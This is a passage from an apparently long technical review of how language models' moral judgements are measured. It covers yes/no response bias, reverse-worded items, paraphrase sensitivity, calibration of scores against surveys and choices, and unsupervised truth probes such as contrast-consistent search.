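Huang's formulas treat "approve" and "oppose" as complements, although they are contraries. Someone with no view could truthfully answer "no" to both, which would give b = −1 without any response bias. Huang acknowledges this and gives several reasons to think it doesn't explain the results. The most convincing is that a model that truthfully answered "no" to both questions should also choose the letter for "no" both times. Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not, though only 11 dilemmas had usable answers. In addition, GPT-5.4 mini was undecided on nearly everything but had almost no tendency to favour "no".

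The other evidence comes from replies in which models stated what they would do in their own words, without fixed answer words. Two judge models from different families recorded which course of action each reply chose. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both had scored, and their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply made a choice, never about which choice it made. In Huang's own check of 120 difficult cases, the judges were also weak on whether a reply made a choice, with one matching the human verdict 88 per cent of the time and the other 78 per cent.

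The choices in these replies also correlated with the graded ratings across the dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87 in the 21 configurations with free-text data. The correlation was just as high with the stance z. This shows that a model ranked the dilemmas similarly under both methods, but the correlation would not change if free text made the model more favourable to every action by the same amount.

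The method removes the pull of "yes" and "no" but still forces a choice, which also helps explain the high rate of clear choices. One of the prompts began with "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action, which leaves little room for a model that considers both options acceptable.

### A pull toward "no", or toward rejection?

Braun (2025) concluded in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that models are biased toward answering "no", having expected them to agree too readily, as people do. Five post-trained models classified legal texts under different wordings of the question. For a contract clause, for example, the neutral version asked them to choose between "Valid" and "Void", while other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, replacing the neutral question with a plain yes-or-no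 question raised the number of negative verdicts by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

The conclusion about the word "no" depends on the question with "disagree". For four of the five models, Braun counted more "no" answers to this question than negative verdicts in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the positive verdicts, and there were far fewer "no" answers than positive verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave 2,915 positive verdicts in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

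Treating "agree" and "disagree" as a flip pair avoids the neutral version. A consistent model would answer "no" to half of these questions. In Braun's English totals, GPT-4o answered "no" 51 per cent of the time and the other four models 35 to 40 per cent, which gives those four a bias of +0.20 to +0.30 toward "yes".

All five English results shift toward the negative verdict, which means "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. Part of the shift may come from the neutral version, because it always listed the positive option first. Each version also had only one prompt. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The data are still good evidence that the form of a question changes the verdict, but they don't show a general preference for the word "no".

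### Reverse-worded questionnaire items

Psychologists use the same arithmetic for questionnaires. "I worry about things" is a forward-worded item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-worded one. If F and R are a respondent's average ratings of the two kinds of item and M is the middle of the scale, then

trait = M + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − M

On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items has a trait score of 3.2, close to the middle, and a bias of +0.8. On the forward items alone, this person would have scored as clearly neurotic.

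In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the forward items agreed less with the reverse ones, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Among the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Larger open-weight models were not significantly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones but more biased than people.

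These percentages describe differences between models, so they partly reflect how similar the models' traits were. If every model had the same personality, even a tiny response bias would explain all the remaining variation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by such scores than against models having stable traits. The questionnaire measured personality, not norms, but an evaluator who ranks models by their agreement with a list of moral statements would face the same problem.

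Reversed items can also introduce errors. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected their earlier audit, in which models had answered a workplace survey as Lithuanian employees. The audit had reported that GPT-5.4 mini agreed with statements more than people did, by 1.29 human standard deviations. Two mistakes had inflated this figure. The audit had converted people's answers to reverse-worded items so that a high number always meant a positive attitude, but it had not converted the model's answers. Its index also subtracted agreement with reverse-worded items from agreement with forward-worded ones, so it rose with consistent answers rather than with a habit of agreeing. Correcting both mistakes reduced the difference to 0.21.

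The new audit also covers models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale, which makes their output similar to an answer-word score. Several of these still agreed more than people did, but for different reasons. Solar Decide Flash agreed much more with both forward and reverse items, as expected from acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed with forward items slightly less than people did, but agreed with reverse items, such as "I usually resist new ideas", 6.2 standard deviations more. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Both models would look acquiescent on a single bias score, so evaluators should also look at forward and reverse items separately.

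### "No" and doing nothing

In moral dilemmas, "no" often means doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, and Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that it was stronger in models than in people. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it with 218 pairs of scenarios. In the first scenario of one pair, a friend is waiting for permission to put down an injured deer, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first scenario and die in the second, so its answers can't come from a view on whether the deer should be put down.

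Across the thirteen models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. But "no" always meant inaction, so a model biased toward the word "no" would give the same answers as one biased toward inaction. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would distinguish the two biases.

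Lee and colleagues kept scenarios that divided five versions of a model, each instructed to follow a different ethical theory. The eight models in the main test answered "no" twice on an average of 30 per cent of the pairs from these scenarios, compared with about 12 per cent of the discarded pairs. This difference fits Huang's finding that response bias is strongest when a model is undecided.

Reasoning helped only when it came before the answer. Asking the models to think step by step lowered the share of double "no" answers from 30 to 14 per cent, although double "yes" answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then the best argument against it raised the share of double "no" answers to 40 per cent.

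### Corrections for likelihood comparisons

The flip pair works even better with answer-word scores than with sampled answers. If A₁ is the score for the "approve" question and A₂ the score for the "oppose" question, then

stance = (A₁ − A₂) / 2

bias = (A₁ + A₂) / 2

In the earlier example with θ = 0.1, m = −0.3 and s = 0.2, the two scores are −1.0 and −2.0, so the stance is +0.5 and the bias is −1.5. If the susceptibility m doubles to −0.6, the scores become −2.5 and −3.5. The stance stays at +0.5, but z, which uses probabilities, falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Using logarithms prevents the bias from shrinking the stance, as long as the bias acts as Huang's fit assumes. It can also show differences between norms when every sampled answer would be "no".

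This requires a model that exposes its token probabilities. Huang compared those probabilities with sampled answers in two open-weight models and found that they matched closely. For such models, asking both questions in both orders takes little compute. Adding the letters means eight prompts per norm instead of one. It also introduces preferences for particular letters, such as Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.40 toward B. A base model may also not follow the instruction about what the letters mean.

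A sentence score has no reply word, so a habit of answering "yes" or "no" can't affect it directly. But the rarity of "not" creates a similar bias by favouring every norm over its negation. An evaluator can cancel this bias by also scoring a norm about the opposite action. Suppose "You should lie to protect a friend" has its earlier sentence score of +1.6, and "You should tell the truth about a friend" scores +4.4. Half the difference is −1.4, which counts against lying, and half the sum is +3.0, the advantage that both norms share. True opposites are hard to find, though. Someone can avoid lying by saying nothing, and people may have their own reasons for writing about honesty more or less often than about lying.

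Asking for free-text replies avoids the words "yes" and "no", but it also gives up the likelihood comparison. The prompt should allow the answer that either course of action is acceptable, and anyone sorting the replies needs a category for it.

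## Rewording, and what the size of the gap means

Flip pairs reveal one kind of unwanted influence on an answer. The fourth premise also requires a norm's score to stay stable under changes that don't reverse the question, such as a synonym, a new label on an answer option or a different instruction. The fifth premise, that a bigger gap means a firmer commitment, depends on the fourth, because if the gap changes with every rewording, there is no single size to interpret.

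### Paraphrase variance

Suppose an evaluator words a norm in K ways that mean the same and gets sentence scores s₁ to s_K, with an average of s̄. The paraphrase variance is the average squared distance of the scores from s̄:

paraphrase variance = ((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s_K − s̄)²) / K

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, has the same unit as the scores. The table gives invented scores for two norms, each worded five ways.

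| Norm | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should return borrowed books | +1.1, +1.0, +0.9, +0.8, +0.7 | +0.9 | 0.14 |
| You should lie to protect a friend | +2.4, +1.9, +1.5, −0.6, −0.7 | +0.9 | 1.30 |

Every wording favours returning books, while two of the five come out against lying. Reporting only the averages would hide this difference. The average for lying also depends on how much each wording counts. It would fall to about −0.3 if the two negative wordings together carried 85 per cent of the weight. No choice of weights could bring the average for returning books below +0.7.

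Some variance in the score across paraphrases is legitimate because few paraphrases are exact; "required to", for example, is stronger than "should". Variance from changes that don't affect the norm is a reason to trust the score less.

### Averaging over question forms

Averaging is nevertheless a common remedy, and Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked out its statistics early on. They gave 28 post-trained models 687 scenarios in which one of two actions was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither was. Each scenario came in six question forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. The team sampled replies, sorted them by the action chosen, and combined the forms:

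P(action) = Σ P(action | form z) × p(z)

Here p(z) is the weight of form z. Scherrer and colleagues gave all six forms equal weight but warn that other weights can lead to different conclusions. Ideally, the weights would reflect how users phrase their questions, which is hard to model.

An average of 0.5 can mean that the model is undecided on every form, or that it is certain on every form but changes its mind between them. To separate these cases, Scherrer and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain choice between two actions and 1 bit for an even split. With equal weights, their measures fit together as follows:

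entropy of the average = average entropy within a form + disagreement between forms

A model that picks at random on all six forms has 1 bit of uncertainty within each form and none from differences between forms. A model that always picks a given action on three forms and never picks it on the other three has no uncertainty within each form and 1 bit from differences between them.

On the easy scenarios, most models chose the better action, but several of the smallest seemed unsure. Three small OpenAI models were confident on each question form but gave contradictory answers across forms, partly because of the order of the options. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were consistent across forms but unsure on each one. Averages alone would have made both groups look undecided.

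### How often rewording changes an answer

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels for the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 per cent of Llama 2 7B's answers, about as many as would change if it had chosen at random both times. The same edit changed 38 per cent of Mistral 7B's answers, 36 per cent of Llama 3 8B's and 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Changing "Respond with one word only" to "Can you respond with one word only?" changed 69 per cent of Llama 2 7B's answers and 11 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's.

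They also found that the original scenarios put some attributes in the first option about three times as often as in the second. A model that favoured the label "Case 1" could therefore appear to favour saving larger groups, or pets. Averaging over thousands of scenarios doesn't remove this bias if they all share it.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) also tested sampled answers in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They took 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and made three paraphrases and two reversals of each, one reversal with a negation and one that stated the opposite without a negation word. They measured the match between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative if the answers tend to be opposite. A respondent with a firm view on every statement should score close to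 1 on the paraphrases and close to −1 on the reversals. The table covers the 50 statements that six students also answered.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B did as well as the students on paraphrases but reversed its answers much less reliably. A paraphrase test alone is therefore too easy, since a model that agreed with everything would pass it. The reversals were about equally weak with and without a negation word, so trouble with "not" can't be the whole explanation. A tendency to agree would weaken both kinds of reversal, and most of the models did mainly agree with the statements they answered reliably. The students fell short of −1 too, perhaps because some of them rejected both a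 policy and its opposite.

Ceron and colleagues discarded every statement on which a model failed any of their tests, rather than averaging the unstable answers. This prevents an average from hiding a change of sign, but it limits the results to statements on which the model is consistent. The two smallest models had too few such statements left in most policy areas to show a position.

Newer models seem to handle ordinary paraphrases better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on clinical cases after rewriting the value-laden phrases, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words. On average, fewer than 9 per cent of decisions differed from the model's usual one, compared with 3 per cent when the identical prompt was repeated. The difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the ethical content of a case changed far more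 decisions. Repeating the prompt is an important control because sampled answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. This variation probably explains some of the changes that Oh and Demberg counted.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result for four models and 262 prompts, about choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Paraphrasing did not reliably change how often the models prioritised the dog or its counterpart in the other prompts. These are overall rates, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

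Changes that go further than a paraphrase still have large effects. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements of interpersonal dilemmas from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the judgement stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, because the events are the same but a reader may reasonably trust a first-person account of a quarrel less than a neutral one.

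A steadier score isn't necessarily a better measure of values. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it assessed itself. On the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, the training reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But when given each side's account of the same conflict in turn, the model still agreed with both narrators in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. Placing four arbitrary examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the share of changed verdicts even more, to 4.3 per cent, but slightly raised the rate of agreement with both narrators, to 48.8 per cent. Only carefully chosen examples improved both figures. An evaluator who picks the prompt with the most stable scores may therefore just be picking the one that influences the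 model most.

### Which kind of score is most stable

The most direct comparison of scoring methods comes from Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They put 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, to post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and to some base models. For each question, they calculated a distribution over the answer options in three ways:

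- The token method compares the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B". It is an answer-word score with more than two answers.
- The sequence method scores the whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree". It takes 1 / perplexity for each option and divides by the total.
- The text method samples ten replies and counts how often each option occurs.

They then varied the prompt. One version gave a plain instruction, another started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a third included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels and replaced letters with numbers. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the top option changes between two versions. An option can stay on top even if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so they also measured how far the whole distribution moved.

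All three methods had considerable mismatch rates, although larger models did better. The sequence method was the most stable on average. When the prompt style changed, it had lower mismatch rates on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral, and its distributions moved less on every model. Neither of the remaining two methods was consistently better than the other. Models that were sensitive to the prompt style were usually also sensitive to the option labels. The correlation between the two mismatch rates ranged from 0.65 to 0.93, depending on the method.

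Part of the sequence method's advantage probably comes from arithmetic. Suppose two options of four tokens each have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. Normalised directly, they get 0.99 and 0.01. But perplexity averages over the tokens, so the method takes the fourth root of each probability before normalising, and the result is 0.76 and 0.24. Rewording the question tends to change such flat distributions less. This can't explain why the top option also changed less often on some models, so the method may have a real advantage too. Shen and colleagues point out that stability alone proves little, since a method that gave every option the same probability whatever the question would be perfectly stable and meaningless.

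Tokenizers treat an option letter with a space before it and the letter alone as different tokens, and some models in the study put more probability on the version with the space. For models such as Bloomz, measuring one version instead of the other could change more than half of the answers. Shen and colleagues counted both in their main results. An evaluator who overlooked the space could report very different values for the same model and prompt.

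These results don't apply directly to sentence scores. The scored sequences were answers to a question, chosen from options already listed in the prompt. A free-standing norm such as "You should keep promises" has no such list before it and shares probability with every other sentence that could start a text. The study gives a reason to score whole answers instead of single letters, but it doesn't show that scores for whole norms are stable.

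### Three things the size could match

Even if the gap is stable, an evaluator still has to interpret it. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. For a norm, it is unclear what the probability should match. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether one should report a colleague's theft, and "yes" receives 0.7 of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". That figure could be calibrated in at least three senses.

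| What 0.7 should match | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent of the answers given with this confidence are correct | norms with an agreed right answer |
| 70 per cent of people hold the norm | a survey of a specified population |
| the model follows the norm in 70 per cent of relevant choices | decisions by the model in other tasks |

Whether a score is accurate depends on which sense is meant. If 40 per cent of people think one should report the theft, and the model recommends reporting it in 95 of 100 concrete cases, then 0.7 is too high in the second sense (the share of people who agree) and too low in the third (how often the model recommends it). We can check the score in the first sense only where people agree on the answer. We could do so with the 687 easy scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, but we would learn little from good results there about disputed norms, where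 the size of the gap is of most interest.

A sentence score makes this harder still, because even after normalising it isn't a probability of anything that could come true or false.

### Correct answers and the effect of post-training

Most research on calibration concerns the first sense and uses factual questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards replies people prefer) make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

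*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines calibration over meanings, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Base models were well calibrated in this sense too, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Either post-training or reasoning step by step before answering could destroy this calibration.

The cause isn't entirely clear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so the format might be the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that partly supports this explanation, which is that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The size of a score could then depend on whether the norm appears to come from the model or from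 a user.

Such effects make it risky to compare the size of scores between models. Suppose post-training tripled every answer-word score and did nothing else. A score of +1 would become +3, and the corresponding ratio would rise from 0.73 to 0.95. The model would rank all norms exactly as before, so it would be odd to say that its commitments had tripled. Real post-training also changes the ranking, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of an increase comes from sharper probabilities.

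### The share of people who hold a norm

In the second sense, a calibrated score would reflect public opinion. There is little reason to expect this of a post-trained model, whose probabilities forecast the replies of one assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that such models are poor at matching a distribution even when the prompt specifies it. It measured the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for a perfect match. If a prompt asks for "yes" 70 per cent of the time and the model gives it 95 per cent, the distance is 0.25. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 before post-training and grew with each of the three post-training stages, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Base models did better but were also unreliable.

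Training can reduce this weakness. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on prompts that asked for samples from mathematical distributions improved the match in 12 models, including on kinds of distribution not in the training data. Neither paper used moral opinions as targets, so it's unclear whether this training would help a model reproduce the split of opinion on euthanasia.

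Several studies have compared moral scores with surveys directly. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used the average ratings of 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey and of 8 topics in 40 countries from a Pew survey. They completed sentences such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" with five pairs of judgements: "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", "morally good" and "morally bad", "right" and "wrong", "ethically right" and "ethically wrong", and "ethical" and "unethical". A topic's moral score was the average over the five pairs of

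log P(last token of the positive version) − log P(last token of the negative version)

This is close to an answer-word score, except that the scored word completes a statement. Both versions in the first pair end in "justifiable", so scoring only the last token compares how likely that word is after "always" and after "never", but leaves out the probabilities of "always" and "never" themselves.

On a separate set of 100 norms rated by English speakers, most of them less contentious, the scores from GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings. The match with the international surveys was weaker and depended on the wording:

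| Model and template | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, "In [country] …" | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, "People in [country] believe …" | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large, "In [country] …" | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 Large, "People in [country] believe …" | −0.07 | 0.19 |

The second template mentions what people believe, which is what the surveys measured, but it nearly eliminated GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey. It slightly raised the correlation with the Pew data. When Ramezani and Xu left out the country, GPT-3's correlations were still 0.35 and 0.34. A prompt without a country can't reveal differences between countries, so much of the match comes from differences between topics, such as stealing and divorce.

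In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) tried to replicate this with seven small models and mostly found correlations near zero or below. For GPT-2 Large, with the first template and the World Values Survey, the correlation was −0.03, where Ramezani and Xu had found 0.21. The two teams may have scored different tokens, since Papadopoulou and colleagues describe using the word that follows the prompt. They also replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, which lowers a country's average toward "never justifiable".

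They then looked at each pair of moral words separately. These are the correlations with the World Values Survey for BLOOMZ-560M, the model that did best overall:

| Moral words | "In [country] …" | "People in [country] believe …" |
|---|---|---|
| always / never justifiable | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| right / wrong | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| morally good / bad | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| ethically right / wrong | 0.36 | 0.26 |
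| ethical / unethical | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With the second template, the pair "ethical" and "unethical" suggests that the model's likelihoods partly match moral opinion, while "morally good" and "morally bad" suggests that they run opposite to it. Papadopoulou and colleagues concluded that the choice of moral words mattered more than the choice of template. Averaging over the five word pairs hides the disagreement between them, giving correlations of 0.25 and 0.29 for the two templates.

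Larger models didn't consistently match survey responses better. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to about twenty models. Correlations between log-probability scores and the World Values Survey ranged from −0.41 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger post-trained model, had a correlation of 0.04, and Llama 2 70B had −0.33. GPT-4o reached 0.50, but the team couldn't get token probabilities through its developer's interface, so they asked it for a number between −1 and +1. Its result is therefore evidence about asking a model directly, and doesn't show that likelihood comparisons improve with more capable models.

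Even a high correlation would not show that a model's scores are calibrated, because correlation ignores the unit and the zero point. Suppose people rate three actions at −0.8, −0.2 and +0.6, and a model scores them at +1, +4 and +8. The correlation is 1, although the model's scores are all positive and people rate two of the actions negatively. Both studies by the Utrecht team also rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest +1. If the original scores ran from −5 to −1, a topic at −2 would become +0.5. Papadopoulou and colleagues concluded from mostly positive rescaled scores that the models consider most topics acceptable, but after rescaling, a positive score no longer means that the positive word was more likely.

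### Where zero should be

Because of response bias, a tie between "yes" and "no" is not necessarily neutral. *Contextual calibration*, a correction introduced in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates this bias by replacing the input with a text without content, such as "N/A". Let p be the probabilities of the answer words for the real question, normalised to add up to 1, and p_cf those for the content-free input. The corrected distribution is

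q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

The matrix W divides each answer's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these new numbers by their total, so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier question about lying to protect a friend, "yes" had 0.30 of the probability of the two answers and "no" had 0.70. If the same prompt with "N/A" in place of the norm gives 0.20 and 0.80, dividing the first pair by the second yields 1.5 for "yes" and 0.875 for "no", which softmax turns into 0.65 and 0.35. "Yes" now scores higher because the norm made it more likely than the content-free prompt did. On the logarithmic scale, the division amounts to subtracting the content-free score from the answer-word score, which gives −0.85 − (−1.39) = +0.54. The PMI correction uses the same idea.

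The method can greatly improve accuracy on tasks with an answer key. With no examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent on a test of sorting news articles by topic, and from 47.4 to 57.4 per cent on one of classifying questions.

Contextual calibration shifts the point at which one answer overtakes the other, but despite its name, it doesn't make the size of a score meaningful in any of the three senses. If the content-free input gives an even split, there is no bias to remove, but the formula still turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.88.

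The empty input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans toward saying that one follows from the other. Similarly, a model asked whether it agrees with "N/A" might lean toward "no" because there is nothing to agree with, and the correction would then push every real norm toward "yes". Using several empty or random inputs doesn't guarantee a better estimate, since the method that uses random words failed on the same task.

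### The model's own choices

The third sense is the most relevant for predicting how a model will behave. Testing it requires a different task, because replies sampled from the same prompt follow the probabilities being compared and so match them trivially.

Shen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with their ratings of everyday actions. For each survey question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten everyday situations, each with two actions that reflect opposite values, and GPT-4 removed unsuitable ones. For a question about the importance of family, for example, someone's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The models rated each action separately. Shen and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the probability each model had given to the corresponding end of the survey scale.

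The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The text method reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, but no method did well consistently, and for some smaller models the correlation was negative or not significant. A correlation of 0.3 means the survey answer accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers did not fully check the scenarios, which may partly explain the low correlations. For example, someone can value family highly and still think a care home is best for everyone. The ratings are also answers rather than actions, so the link to what a model does as an assistant could be weaker or stronger.

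Asking a model how sure it is, instead of using probabilities, revealed almost nothing about the stability of its answers, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models of this size answer questions about values ten times each and state their confidence from 0 to 1. The correlation between average confidence and the consistency of the answers ranged from −0.36 to 0.30, depending on the model and task.

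Repeating the question has limits as well, because a model can give the same answer every time to one exact prompt and a different answer when a word changes. Mistral 7B gave the same answer all ten times to every item of a questionnaire in which respondents say how similar they are to a described person. After small changes to the prompts, it kept its original answer only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected from picking at random among the six options.

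Van Nuenen's results with larger models are more encouraging. The consistency of a model's judgements predicted how often changes to the dilemma would reverse them, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. This fits Huang's observation that bias has less effect on questions about which a model is decisive. It also suggests that the size of a gap indicates how much rewording the verdict will withstand. Anyone with access to token probabilities can test this by scoring a list of norms with one set of wordings and counting how often the sign changes with another. If norms that scored around +3 keep their sign more often than those around +1, the size of the gap predicts stability for that model and that kind of prompt, whether or not it reflects how strongly the model holds the norm.

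## Reading truth from a model's internal states

Sentence scores, answer-word scores and agreement rates all measure a model's output, so common wordings and response biases can distort them. A probe is a small classifier that labels a sentence using the numbers the model computes while processing it, rather than the model's output. Most probes concern factual statements such as "Paris is in France", because researchers can check the labels against known answers.

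A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vector of a sentence's last token can contain information about everything before it, so researchers usually use that one. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

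p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the vector, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and p(x) rises as x moves along it. If true statements lie further along some direction than false ones, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

A model trained to predict text might develop a truth direction because distinguishing true text from false could help it predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Their toy model, a one-layer network trained on data with this pattern, did develop a truth direction.

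### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, but labels record what people believe, which may differ from what the model has learned. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

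1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the last token's activations, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".
3. Normalise each set separately by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from every x⁺ and the average "No" vector from every x⁻. Otherwise, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
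4. Choose θ and b to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible.

The losses for one question are

consistency loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero if the two outputs add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss also requires one output to be close to zero. The table shows the losses for some invented outputs.

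| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get a single answer, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.85, so the answer is "yes", while outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.15, so the answer is "no". The loss is the same in both cases, so CCS can divide questions into two groups but can't show which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, so accuracy could not fall below 50 per cent.

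"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about a passage. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for CCS, 67.2 per cent for answer-word scores corrected so that each answer won half the time, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompts as that of the answer-word scores. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the answer-word accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggested that CCS could recover what a model had learned even when its answers were wrong. However, CCS was only 61.7 per cent accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the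 six models with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

CCS also trains its probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, so a probe that gives a claim 0.95 and its negation 0.05 doesn't show that the model treats them as opposites. The confidence loss also assumes that one of the two is true. That is reasonable for factual claims such as "cats are mammals", but not for a "should" sentence and its "should not" version, which can both be false. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless extends CCS beyond facts to harmful and safe statements.

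### Why consistency does not identify truth

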